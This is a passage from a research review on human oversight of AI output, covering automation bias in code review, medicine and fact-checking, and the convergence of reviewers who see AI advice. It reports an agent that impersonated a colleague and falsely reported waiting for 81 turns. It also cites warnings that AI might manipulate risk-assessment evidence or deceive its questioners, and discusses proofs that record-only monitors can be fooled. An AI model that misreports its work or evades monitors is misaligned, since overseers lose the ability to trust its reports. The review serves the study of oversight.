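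Most of the misses happened despite extra checks. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory ones. In 23 cases these checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases participants tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the fault. Participants recognised it in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more faults by other means.

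One task shows how a reviewer can actively check code and still miss an error. The program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not necessarily expose the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should then be zero. Participants had to think of that test themselves or spot the error in the code. Some asked the agent for tests or told it to handle unusual cases, so the agent that had made the mistake also chose what to check.

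The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show that the agent caused the misses. People might miss as many silent faults in a colleague's code. The faults also varied in difficulty (participants fixed one 8% of the time and another 75% of the time), and some participants said the low stakes gave them little reason to try harder. The 28 out of 71 result therefore can't be used to estimate how often professional reviewers catch faults. The finding more likely to apply elsewhere is that most participants did extra checks and felt confident, and most still missed the fault.

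### Why watching an agent is hard

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents make such lapses likely. The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, actions and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. It keeps asking for permission to continue, and people who have approved many requests stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Much of what the person reads is the agent's own account of its work, which can conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use weakens the skills the person needs to notice those failures.

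Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies on other people's evidence, much of it about older kinds of automation or from users' own reports. For agents, it draws partly on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), who interviewed developers about how they oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite their finding that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. One of Dissanayake's participants reasoned the same way. But Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers restrict agents in advance and plan the work with them, so part of their oversight had already taken place before an agent ran, even though they did little monitoring during the run.

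Dissanayake and colleagues' results also only partly fit the argument. Participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier programs performed. Those with more experience of AI agents did no worse than the others. Attention can evidently recover when people learn what they missed, but the recovery may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That second group included only six people, so the drop is only suggestive.

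Mitchell and colleagues focus mostly on people who approve an agent's actions as it works. Someone deciding whether to release a model has more time and no stream of permission requests, so approval fatigue is less of a threat. But the volume of material is just as much of a problem, and it leads reviewers to rely on an AI's account of what happened.

### Ratings, transcripts and incidents

Rating is the checkpoint where the use of AI-prepared material is least documented. A developer could show raters a second model's critique of each answer before they score it. This is a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to make limited human attention go further in supervising AI. Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production. Raters may still receive critiques, because a developer could supply them without disclosing the practice.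 Controlled tests address whether critiques improve ratings.

Anthropic describes using AI to grade transcripts. A Claude judge decides whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, meaning that Claude clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. By this measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another analysis, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had Claude models suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, chose between the model's next step and the researcher's. It chose the one from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

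People can then use these verdicts to judge how fast Claude is improving without opening any of the sessions. If a session contains a fault that neither the user nor the judge notices, it counts as a success. Anthropic's test of how well Claude speeds up a training program is less exposed to this problem, because running time and fixed correctness checks determine the score. All three analyses concern ability, but a developer could grade safety tests in the same way, and Anthropic's own warning that AI systems might manipulate key evidence in risk assessments would then apply to the grader.

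Li and colleagues prove that if two runs leave identical records and only one has departed from its goal, no monitor reading only the record can be right about both. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help. A summary contains less than the full log, so more pairs of runs will look identical in it, and five people reading the summary can't tell those runs apart any better than one can.

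*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run whose summary could easily mislead a reviewer. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A summary saying that the agent asked a colleague and never got an answer would fit this run about as well as one in which Alex Turner was away.

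Wang and colleagues' study also shows that an investigation of failures can rest on an AI's reading and still include checks that don't depend on it. The researchers are academics, so the study isn't evidence of how companies investigate incidents. They had Claude read 95 failed runs in full and record where each error began, how it spread and what might have stopped it. According to Claude, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

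The researchers then compared Claude's findings with two sources that did not depend on it. One was a set of labels for 88 runs, in which people had marked the decisive mistake. Claude placed the origin of the error before the marked mistake in 37 of these runs. Wang and colleagues count these cases as compatible with the labels, because an error can begin before the step that decides the outcome. The comparison is therefore lenient, since only a later origin would count against Claude.

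The second check was a simple text search over all 184 logs in the larger collection. In 26 of the 58 runs by one hand-built system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the human annotators had blamed a different agent. The search could not interpret the logs, yet it revealed a cause that the annotators had missed. Neither check tests the 72% and 88% figures, which depend on Claude's reading alone.

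## Do people follow AI advice when it is wrong, and do they then err together?

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left open whether the AI agent caused the misses. Medical researchers have come closer to an answer because they can show a doctor a scan whose diagnosis they already know, add a deliberately wrong suggestion, and count how often the doctor repeats it. None of these doctors were overseeing AI systems, but the experiments measure how often people reject wrong advice. Some evidence also bears on whether people who see the same advice make the same mistakes.

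### Radiologists given false suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

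If any wrong rating counts as a miss, the formula for correlated misses gives a correlation with the supposed AI's errors of about 0.56 for the inexperienced radiologists and about 0.37 for the very experienced ones. The more experienced radiologists were more independent of the AI, but accuracy barely differed between the groups when its suggestions were correct, so a test using only correct suggestions would have hidden most of the difference between them.

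However, none of the radiologists read the mammograms without a suggestion. Some of the 12 may have been hard to rate, and the radiologists might have got those wrong anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says the experiment has strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures to practice because the AI system was simulated.

A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks were false, pointing to harmless features of the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers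 and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

These were false alarms, but false reassurance matters more at a checkpoint, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested its effect on trainee radiologists. Misleading risk estimates nearly halved early-stage trainees' diagnostic accuracy on malignant cases, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. Even when the AI was correct, the early-stage trainees gave malignant cases the right BI-RADS rating only 44% of the time, so part of their problem was a lack of skill.

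Expertise protected people from bad advice in all three experiments, but to different degrees. False aneurysm marks didn't sway the most experienced readers, yet Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced group still got more than half of the misleadingly labelled mammograms wrong. So a developer can't assume that senior reviewers will resist bad advice, even if they resist it better than junior ones.

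### Doctors with a chatbot

A language model's advice is longer and more persuasive than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with conventional resources. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

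Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the flawed advice did not lower scores on those three, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger.

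The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the loss came from bad advice and how much from sound advice. Compared with working alone, the first group may have done better because of sound advice, and the second may have done worse because of bad advice. Only the second effect is over-reliance in the strict sense. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it, but the course clearly wasn't enough to make bad advice harmless.

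A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

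The traffic light averaged the outputs of three models from different families, so the doctors were using more AI to catch AI errors. This may work well against errors that researchers insert, because nothing in particular would cause the other models to make the same errors. It would work less well against mistakes that models tend to make together, because the light would be green in the cases that most need a separate human judgement. The correlations that Kohli and others measured suggest that there are many such mistakes.

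The wider literature gives little reason to expect explanations to solve the problem. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies with a total of 19,774 participants. It concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Both highly technical and overly simple explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Making people put more effort into verification looked more promising. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

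Romeo and Conti included only studies about automation bias or over-reliance. These studies are useful for learning what makes people more or less likely to follow bad advice, but much less useful for estimating how often people do so in ordinary work, where nobody has chosen the cases to reveal the bias.

### More accurate overall, less accurate where the AI errs

AI assistance often improves results. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured gains and losses in the same people. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They answered alone first, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites what it finds, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved and one got worse.

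The reported counts also let us separate the questions CORA got right from those it got wrong. We calculated the last two rows of this table by subtracting those counts.

| Decisions | Doctor correct before seeing CORA | Doctor correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) |
| 644 where CORA was right | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) |
| 92 where CORA was wrong | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) |

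In the cases that CORA got wrong, the doctors were right about half the time when working alone and about a third of the time after seeing its answer. The share of decisions on which doctor and AI were both wrong rose from 6.0% to 8.3%, and the correlation between their errors rose from about 0.15 to 0.49. The doctors therefore resemble the reviewer in the invented example, who becomes more accurate and less useful.

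The doctors' errors weren't fully independent of CORA's even before they saw its answers. Working alone, they did worse on the questions CORA got wrong than on the others, as one would expect if some questions are hard for everyone. But difficulty can't explain why their accuracy on those 92 decisions fell after they saw CORA's answers, since the questions stayed the same. The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. It was also small, and the fall comes from 17 decisions in which a doctor gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one.

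These doctors made more errors by under-relying on CORA than by over-relying on it. In 171 decisions, the doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of them the doctor still ended up wrong. If the doctor alone decides, reducing those 61 errors deserves more attention than preventing the 17 from over-reliance. The priorities are different for a developer who already runs the AI as a separate check, because that check has the right answer in all 61 cases, while in the 17 the doctor and the AI are both wrong and neither can catch the error.

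Citations seem to affect both kinds of error. The doctors rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When they saw no support for a wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they did so in only 8 of 23. They also accepted correct advice more often when they saw support for it, 76.9% of the time compared with 34.0% when they saw none. It made sense to consider support, because CORA was right much more often when its citations supported its answer. However, the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors who were already convinced by an answer may have read its sources more generously, so the figures can't show that the citations changed anyone's mind.

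Whether assistance helps on average also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment, the doctors gained 16 percentage points where CORA was right and lost 18 where it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, CORA would improve average accuracy unless it was wrong in nearly half of cases. They probably wouldn't, since people may notice that a system is unreliable and stop following its advice. Still, the calculation shows how strong automation bias can occur alongside a large overall benefit.

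*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows the benefit of AI advice when errors are rare. In its randomised crossover trial, pathologists diagnosed tissue samples with and without a model's help. In 477 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, a pathologist who had been wrong without the model was right with it. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120. Even if each of those had misled someone who would otherwise have been right, corrections would have outnumbered new errors by about four to one. To study what people do when the tool fails, Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, and the trial in Pakistan made half of them wrong in one group. Neither study can therefore show whether a good tool does more harm than good.

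### When does a person with AI beat the better of the two?

People can improve by using an AI and still do worse than the AI alone. Seeing CORA's answers made doctors more accurate on these questions, but they were right in 82.6% of the 736 decisions, compared with 87.5% for CORA.

Other trials with doctors had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *AI Consilium*, access to GPT-4 brought no statistically significant improvement over conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) compared showing the AI's opinion first with showing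 it second. Both improved diagnosis, but doctors collaborating with the AI again didn't automatically do better than the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either when people had outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI had outperformed people. Results were also poorer for making decisions than for creating something. Most review tasks are decisions, and developers are likely to use AI assistance most where the AI is already strong. On this evidence, they shouldn't expect a joint verdict to be better than the AI's own just because a person took part.

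A person can only improve on a stronger AI by recognising its mistakes, and people often misjudge which outputs are wrong. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors using a reasoning model without tools trusted a wrong output in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37. They made fewer such errors overall with an agent whose reasoning included tool use they could verify. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might reduce the first kind of error but increase the second, because general scepticism doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

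These comparisons don't settle whether to keep a separate human check, because they measure only which single verdict is most accurate. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were, on average, much less accurate than CORA, but they still gave 48 correct answers where CORA was wrong.

### Do code reviewers look only where the tool pointed?

In medicine, the AI usually answers a question somebody has already asked. A code reviewer must also decide where to look for problems, and an AI review could narrow that search even if all its advice is correct. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this with 29 developers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 quality problems, from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small programs. They then compared 72 reviews, split equally among three conditions. Developers reviewed the code from scratch, started from a review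 by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), or started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as automatic.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported 11.8 problems on average, compared with 7.7 for those who started from scratch. But they found no more of the problems planted in the code. The median was 50% in both groups, although ChatGPT's review had already listed 42% on average. The extra problems were mostly minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the additional problems that ChatGPT found at 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. In one program, ChatGPT missed that the code used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

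We can roughly estimate how much the developers could have added. Suppose one reviewer finds half of the planted problems and ChatGPT separately finds 42%. If the two are independent, together they find 71%. People who began with ChatGPT's list found about 50%. The true loss is probably smaller than 21 points, because some problems are hard for both, and the calculation mixes a median with an average. Even so, merging two separate reviews would probably have caught more than giving reviewers ChatGPT's list at the start. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the person has submitted comments.

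Reviewers in the experiment kept searching for problems beyond ChatGPT's list, though apparently less widely than people working from scratch. They kept about 7.1 of the listed problems and therefore added about 4.7 of their own, compared with the 7.7 that people working from scratch found. Some of that difference must be problems they would have found anyway but that ChatGPT had already listed. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that an AI review makes people focus only on the places it mentions, which slightly overstates the result.

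The lines that reviewers commented on also suggest a narrower search among those who had help. Individual reviews covered a similar amount of code with or without help, but together the reviews written from scratch covered 484 different lines, while those based on ChatGPT's covered 371. The assisted reviewers overlapped more, so each additional one covered less new code. This matters to a developer who appoints several reviewers hoping that each will notice something different. Comments are an imperfect record of attention, though, because people also read lines they have nothing to say about.

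GPT-4 is old, and a current model would probably find more of the planted problems. The group with the complete list gives some idea of how people would treat a better tool. They usually reported every planted problem, unsurprisingly, but saved no time because they still had to check each comment. Their results can't show whether people notice what an excellent tool misses, because the list omitted none of the planted problems. As tools improve, reviewers will have fewer omissions to find, and those that remain may be harder to see.

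### Do people who see the same AI output converge?

When most people follow the same wrong suggestion, they must often be wrong together. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced radiologists were wrong on 80.2% of the readings with a wrong suggestion, so two of them chosen at random must both have been wrong on at least 60% of those mammograms, on average. When the suggestion was correct, both could have been wrong on at most about 20%. If a hospital showed two such radiologists the same wrong suggestion and asked for separate opinions, the second opinion would often wrongly confirm the first.

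People's estimates can also converge without anyone adopting the AI's advice outright. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied numerical estimates in pathology and calculated how much weight participants gave to their own earlier estimate and to the AI's. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth, they gave their own a weight of 0.26 and the AI's 0.74. When the AI's was further from the truth, the weights were 0.64 and 0.30. So participants could partly tell good advice from bad, but bad advice still shifted their estimates.

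Suppose the true value is 20, and two people estimate 10 and 30. Their average is exactly right. Both then see an AI estimate of 60. The fitted model, with its weights for poor advice and its small constant, puts their new estimates at about 27 and 39. The AI has moved both estimates upward, so they are closer together but both too high, and averaging them no longer cancels the errors. Someone who saw only the final estimates might take the closer agreement as a sign of greater reliability.

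Annotation, in which people label data for training or testing models, offers more direct evidence. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators assigned topics to transcripts. Their labels agreed with a language model's 43.9% of the time on average when they worked alone, and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. The experts may have been right to accept the suggestions, but because they chose the same labels much less often alone, their assisted labels can't count as independent confirmation that the model was right.

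*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a larger, preregistered experiment on subjective labelling, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Suggestions from a language model made people more confident but not faster, and moved the distribution of their labels towards the model's. Grading the model against these assisted labels, rather than against labels from unassisted people, raised its F1 score by as much as 0.56 on some labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it gave.

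If people label a test set with a model's suggestions in front of them, the model will seem to agree with human judgement partly because it helped to form that judgement. This is a serious distortion for an AI developer who scores the model against those labels, because the developer is partly comparing the model with itself, even if the people considered each label and approved it sincerely.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports a milder effect. People labelled events in ambiguous videos with or without suggested labels. Those who saw suggestions agreed with each other somewhat more (0.67 versus 0.62 on a measure of shared structure), but agreed with a consensus labelling about as much as those who didn't. The paper concludes that the suggestions reduced random noise without distorting judgement. That may be right, since the shift was small, but a consensus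 can itself be mistaken, so similar agreement with it doesn't prove that the suggestions introduced no shared error.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people had a more objective task, correcting AI-extracted entries in tables of emissions data, and showed only a weak tendency to report too few errors. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens made no clear difference to how they treated the next seven, which suggests that they didn't form a lasting view of its reliability early on. People who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer errors uncorrected. Convergence therefore seems to depend on the task and the person. It may be weaker when the reviewer can check an entry against a definite source, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this is the cause.

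When reviewers share an influence, their agreement also misleads anyone who treats their verdicts as independent. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a quality-control method can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if it treats each new judgement as independent while a shared bias persists. For example, if reviewers all prefer longer answers, a second and a third may approve the first one's choice of a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one. A method that assumes independence becomes more confident with each approval, even though the later approvals add almost no information and the effective number of reviewers can stay close to one however many people approve.

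### Four reviewers and one critique

One small exercise came close to testing whether a shared AI critique has this effect on expert reviewers. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) took a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected in 2025. Its four original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.1 for a detailed critique without a rating and gave the same critique to four new people, who rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

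The average fell slightly, from 5.75 to 5.25, but the range shrank from five points to one. Wang, Spinde and colleagues suggest that the critique, with its long list of strengths and weaknesses, may have anchored all four people near the borderline. They also acknowledge that the four judgements may share biases from the critique and so may not be fully independent.

Four people and one paper are too few to establish this, and the researchers chose the paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much. Any new group would probably have disagreed less, just as a student picked for an unusually bad exam result will probably do better next time. No group rated the paper without the critique, so we can't tell how much of the change came from selection. Three of the four new people worked on AI security or language-model security, so they may have shared standards before they read anything.

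The two groups also did different jobs. The original reviewers assessed the paper, and their ratings date from after the authors had replied to criticism. The new people assessed a critique and saw no reply. They could open the paper, but only two did. When someone knows a paper mainly through a balanced list of its merits and faults, a borderline rating may be a reasonable summary of what they have read.

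The new people also didn't simply adopt ChatGPT's rating, which they never saw. When the researchers separately asked ChatGPT to rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, higher than any of the four. If the critique did cause the new people to converge, it did so through the evidence it selected and how it presented that evidence. In that case, hiding an AI system's verdict wouldn't be enough to keep reviewers independent of one another. No one knows what rating the paper deserved, so we can't tell whether they converged on a mistake.

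## Does AI help make people better judges of AI output?

The ChatGPT critique suggests that the content of AI help may matter as much as its accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested this by comparing nine kinds of AI help with no help. The task was checking whether a chatbot's statements were true, which AI developers need done.

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The researchers tested crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific, whom they had screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill.

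An AI rater, built by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on examples written by people, judged the same sentences. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the majority verdict of the rest. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

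The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of each sentence's human raters was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%). The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, so the researchers sent a sentence to people if the AI's confidence was 62% or lower and otherwise kept the AI's verdict.

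This rule sent 280 sentences to people. The AI had scored 60.5% on them and the people's majority vote scored 71.3%, so people got about 30 more right. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on a new set.

Routing by confidence uses people's time well but is a poor way to get a second check on the AI. The figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 125 were on sentences that never went to people, so even perfect human raters could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. If the model is consistently wrong about some kind of sentence, nearly all its runs agree and its confidence is high, so people are least likely to check the errors that most need an independent check.

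### Quotations, reasoning and verdicts

In a second round, Jain and colleagues split raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results plus quotations the AI had selected from them. These two groups received evidence-only assistance, which shows sources or passages but no verdict, reasoning or confidence score. Six groups saw various combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw a short debate consisting of two AI-generated arguments for opposite verdicts.

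On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unassisted raters averaged 67.3%. Only the group with quotations did significantly better, at 73.3%. The six groups that saw reasoning, verdicts or confidence scores did not differ clearly from the unassisted group. But this help had large effects in opposite directions on the sentences that the AI got right and those it got wrong.

| What raters saw | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong | Correct overall | Rater and AI both wrong |
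|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 15% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 14% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 22% |

The 45% and the last column follow from the other figures and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts scored slightly higher overall than unassisted raters, but they agreed with far more of the AI's mistakes. Their errors correlated with the AI's at about 0.44, compared with about 0.10 for unassisted raters. Doctors' errors changed in much the same way after they saw CORA's answers.

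For raters with quotations, the correlation between their errors and the AI's was about 0.17, also higher than for unassisted raters. But they and the AI were wrong together no more often. The correlation rose because quotations removed the raters' errors mainly where the AI was right. A developer who tracked only the correlation would conclude that the raters had become less independent, even though they still caught at least as many of the AI's mistakes.

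Three kinds of help caused statistically significant over-reliance. Two combined quotations, reasoning and verdicts, one with a confidence score and one without. The third showed a verdict and a confidence score but no reasons. Raters who saw a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, also did somewhat worse where the AI was wrong, but these differences could be due to chance. The results therefore don't show that hiding the verdict is enough to prevent over-reliance if raters still see the AI's reasoning.

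This happened even though the tutorial and a notice beside the assistant's output both warned raters that it made mistakes. In a further test, raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unassisted raters where the AI was wrong. The bonus seemed to help people working alone, whose accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%.

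Showing raters only search results, or showing them a debate, did not help them where the AI was right or harm them where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored both kinds of help. The debate was twice as long as the next longest kind of help, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, so we can learn little from this result about what a good debate could do.

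The average gain from quotations (p = 0.023) is less certain than it looks, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with one baseline. Across nine comparisons, chance alone could produce at least one difference this strong up to about a fifth of the time. Quotations did significantly better than only two of the other kinds of help, the debate and a verdict with a confidence score. Among raters who could earn the bonus, the gain shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a loss of a few points where the AI was wrong.

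The contrast with verdicts is better supported, because the harm from verdicts was large and appeared again among raters with a bonus. It also agrees with 2023 work by Si, Goyal and colleagues, which Jain and colleagues cite. That work found that in a general fact-checking task, retrieved passages avoided the over-reliance that a model's explanations caused.

### The benefit disappeared with practice

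To test what quotations could add to the combined system, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations and took majority votes. The system's overall accuracy was 91.3% when these raters handled the 280 sentences, compared with 89.3% when the unassisted raters from the first round did. The difference probably overstates the effect of the quotations, because anyone from the earlier rounds could take part and many of the assisted raters therefore had more practice than the unassisted ones. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have raised the score.

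A third round allowed a fairer comparison, because all the groups came from the same experienced pool and worked at the same time. Unassisted raters scored 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round. Practice had therefore improved them slightly more than the quotations had improved the earlier raters. Adding quotations no longer made a significant difference, as the combined system scored 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. Showing raters the AI's complete output, including its verdict and confidence score, now lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

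A plausible explanation is that practised raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so the quotations added little, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. AI may also have contributed to the unassisted raters' improvement, since people who had used the assistant in earlier rounds could join this group. They may have learned to break up sentences and search for sources by watching the assistant do it.

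A developer who tests a form of help on new reviewers therefore can't assume it will still help them later. The right division of labour may change too. Jain and colleagues expect their cut-off to need adjusting as people and models improve, although the 62% they treated as best for most of their work remained close to the best for practised raters.

All nine kinds of help also made raters slower. Search results and quotations were among the slowest, perhaps because people followed the links. This may be a good sign, since raters who open a source are doing some of the checking themselves. But developers who adopt evidence-only assistance to speed up review may be disappointed.

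### Questioning a model about its own answer

DeepMind's raters had help from a separate fact-checking model, but a reviewer may be able to ask only the model under review. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn the truth from such a model by talking to it.

In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone, then talked to the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They could not look anything up elsewhere. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and gave each person three questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly and one that it got wrong.

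The extended paper identifies the model in this experiment as GPT-4 in one introductory passage but as GPT-3.5 in the methods and an appendix. The peer-reviewed version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias* (2026), establishes that this experiment used GPT-3.5 and the second used GPT-4. Both models date from 2023, so the results are more useful as evidence about people than as a measure of what chatbots can do.

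People were right 55% of the time when they guessed alone and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answer to every question. They had received advice on how to spot its mistakes, such as resetting the conversation and repeating a question to see whether the answer changed.

People gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model was wrong. In 20 of the 72, GPT-3.5 had argued for the right answer during the conversation, even though it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it earlier. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from what they learned, or both. This questioning exposed or corrected about a fifth of the 192 mistakes. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work badly against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled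 at deception.

Before the conversation, half the participants also read an argument from the model for each of the two answers. They ended up right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant overall benefit. But the arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong. They also made people less deferential to the model. On average, the odds people gave to the model's preferred answer rose about threefold if they had read both arguments and about fivefold if they had not.

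The gain on the model's mistakes is the kind a second check needs, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The debate in DeepMind's experiment also produced no similar gain. The arguments may have worked better in this study because people could then question the model about them.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them search the web. They hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through the same 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without generative AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

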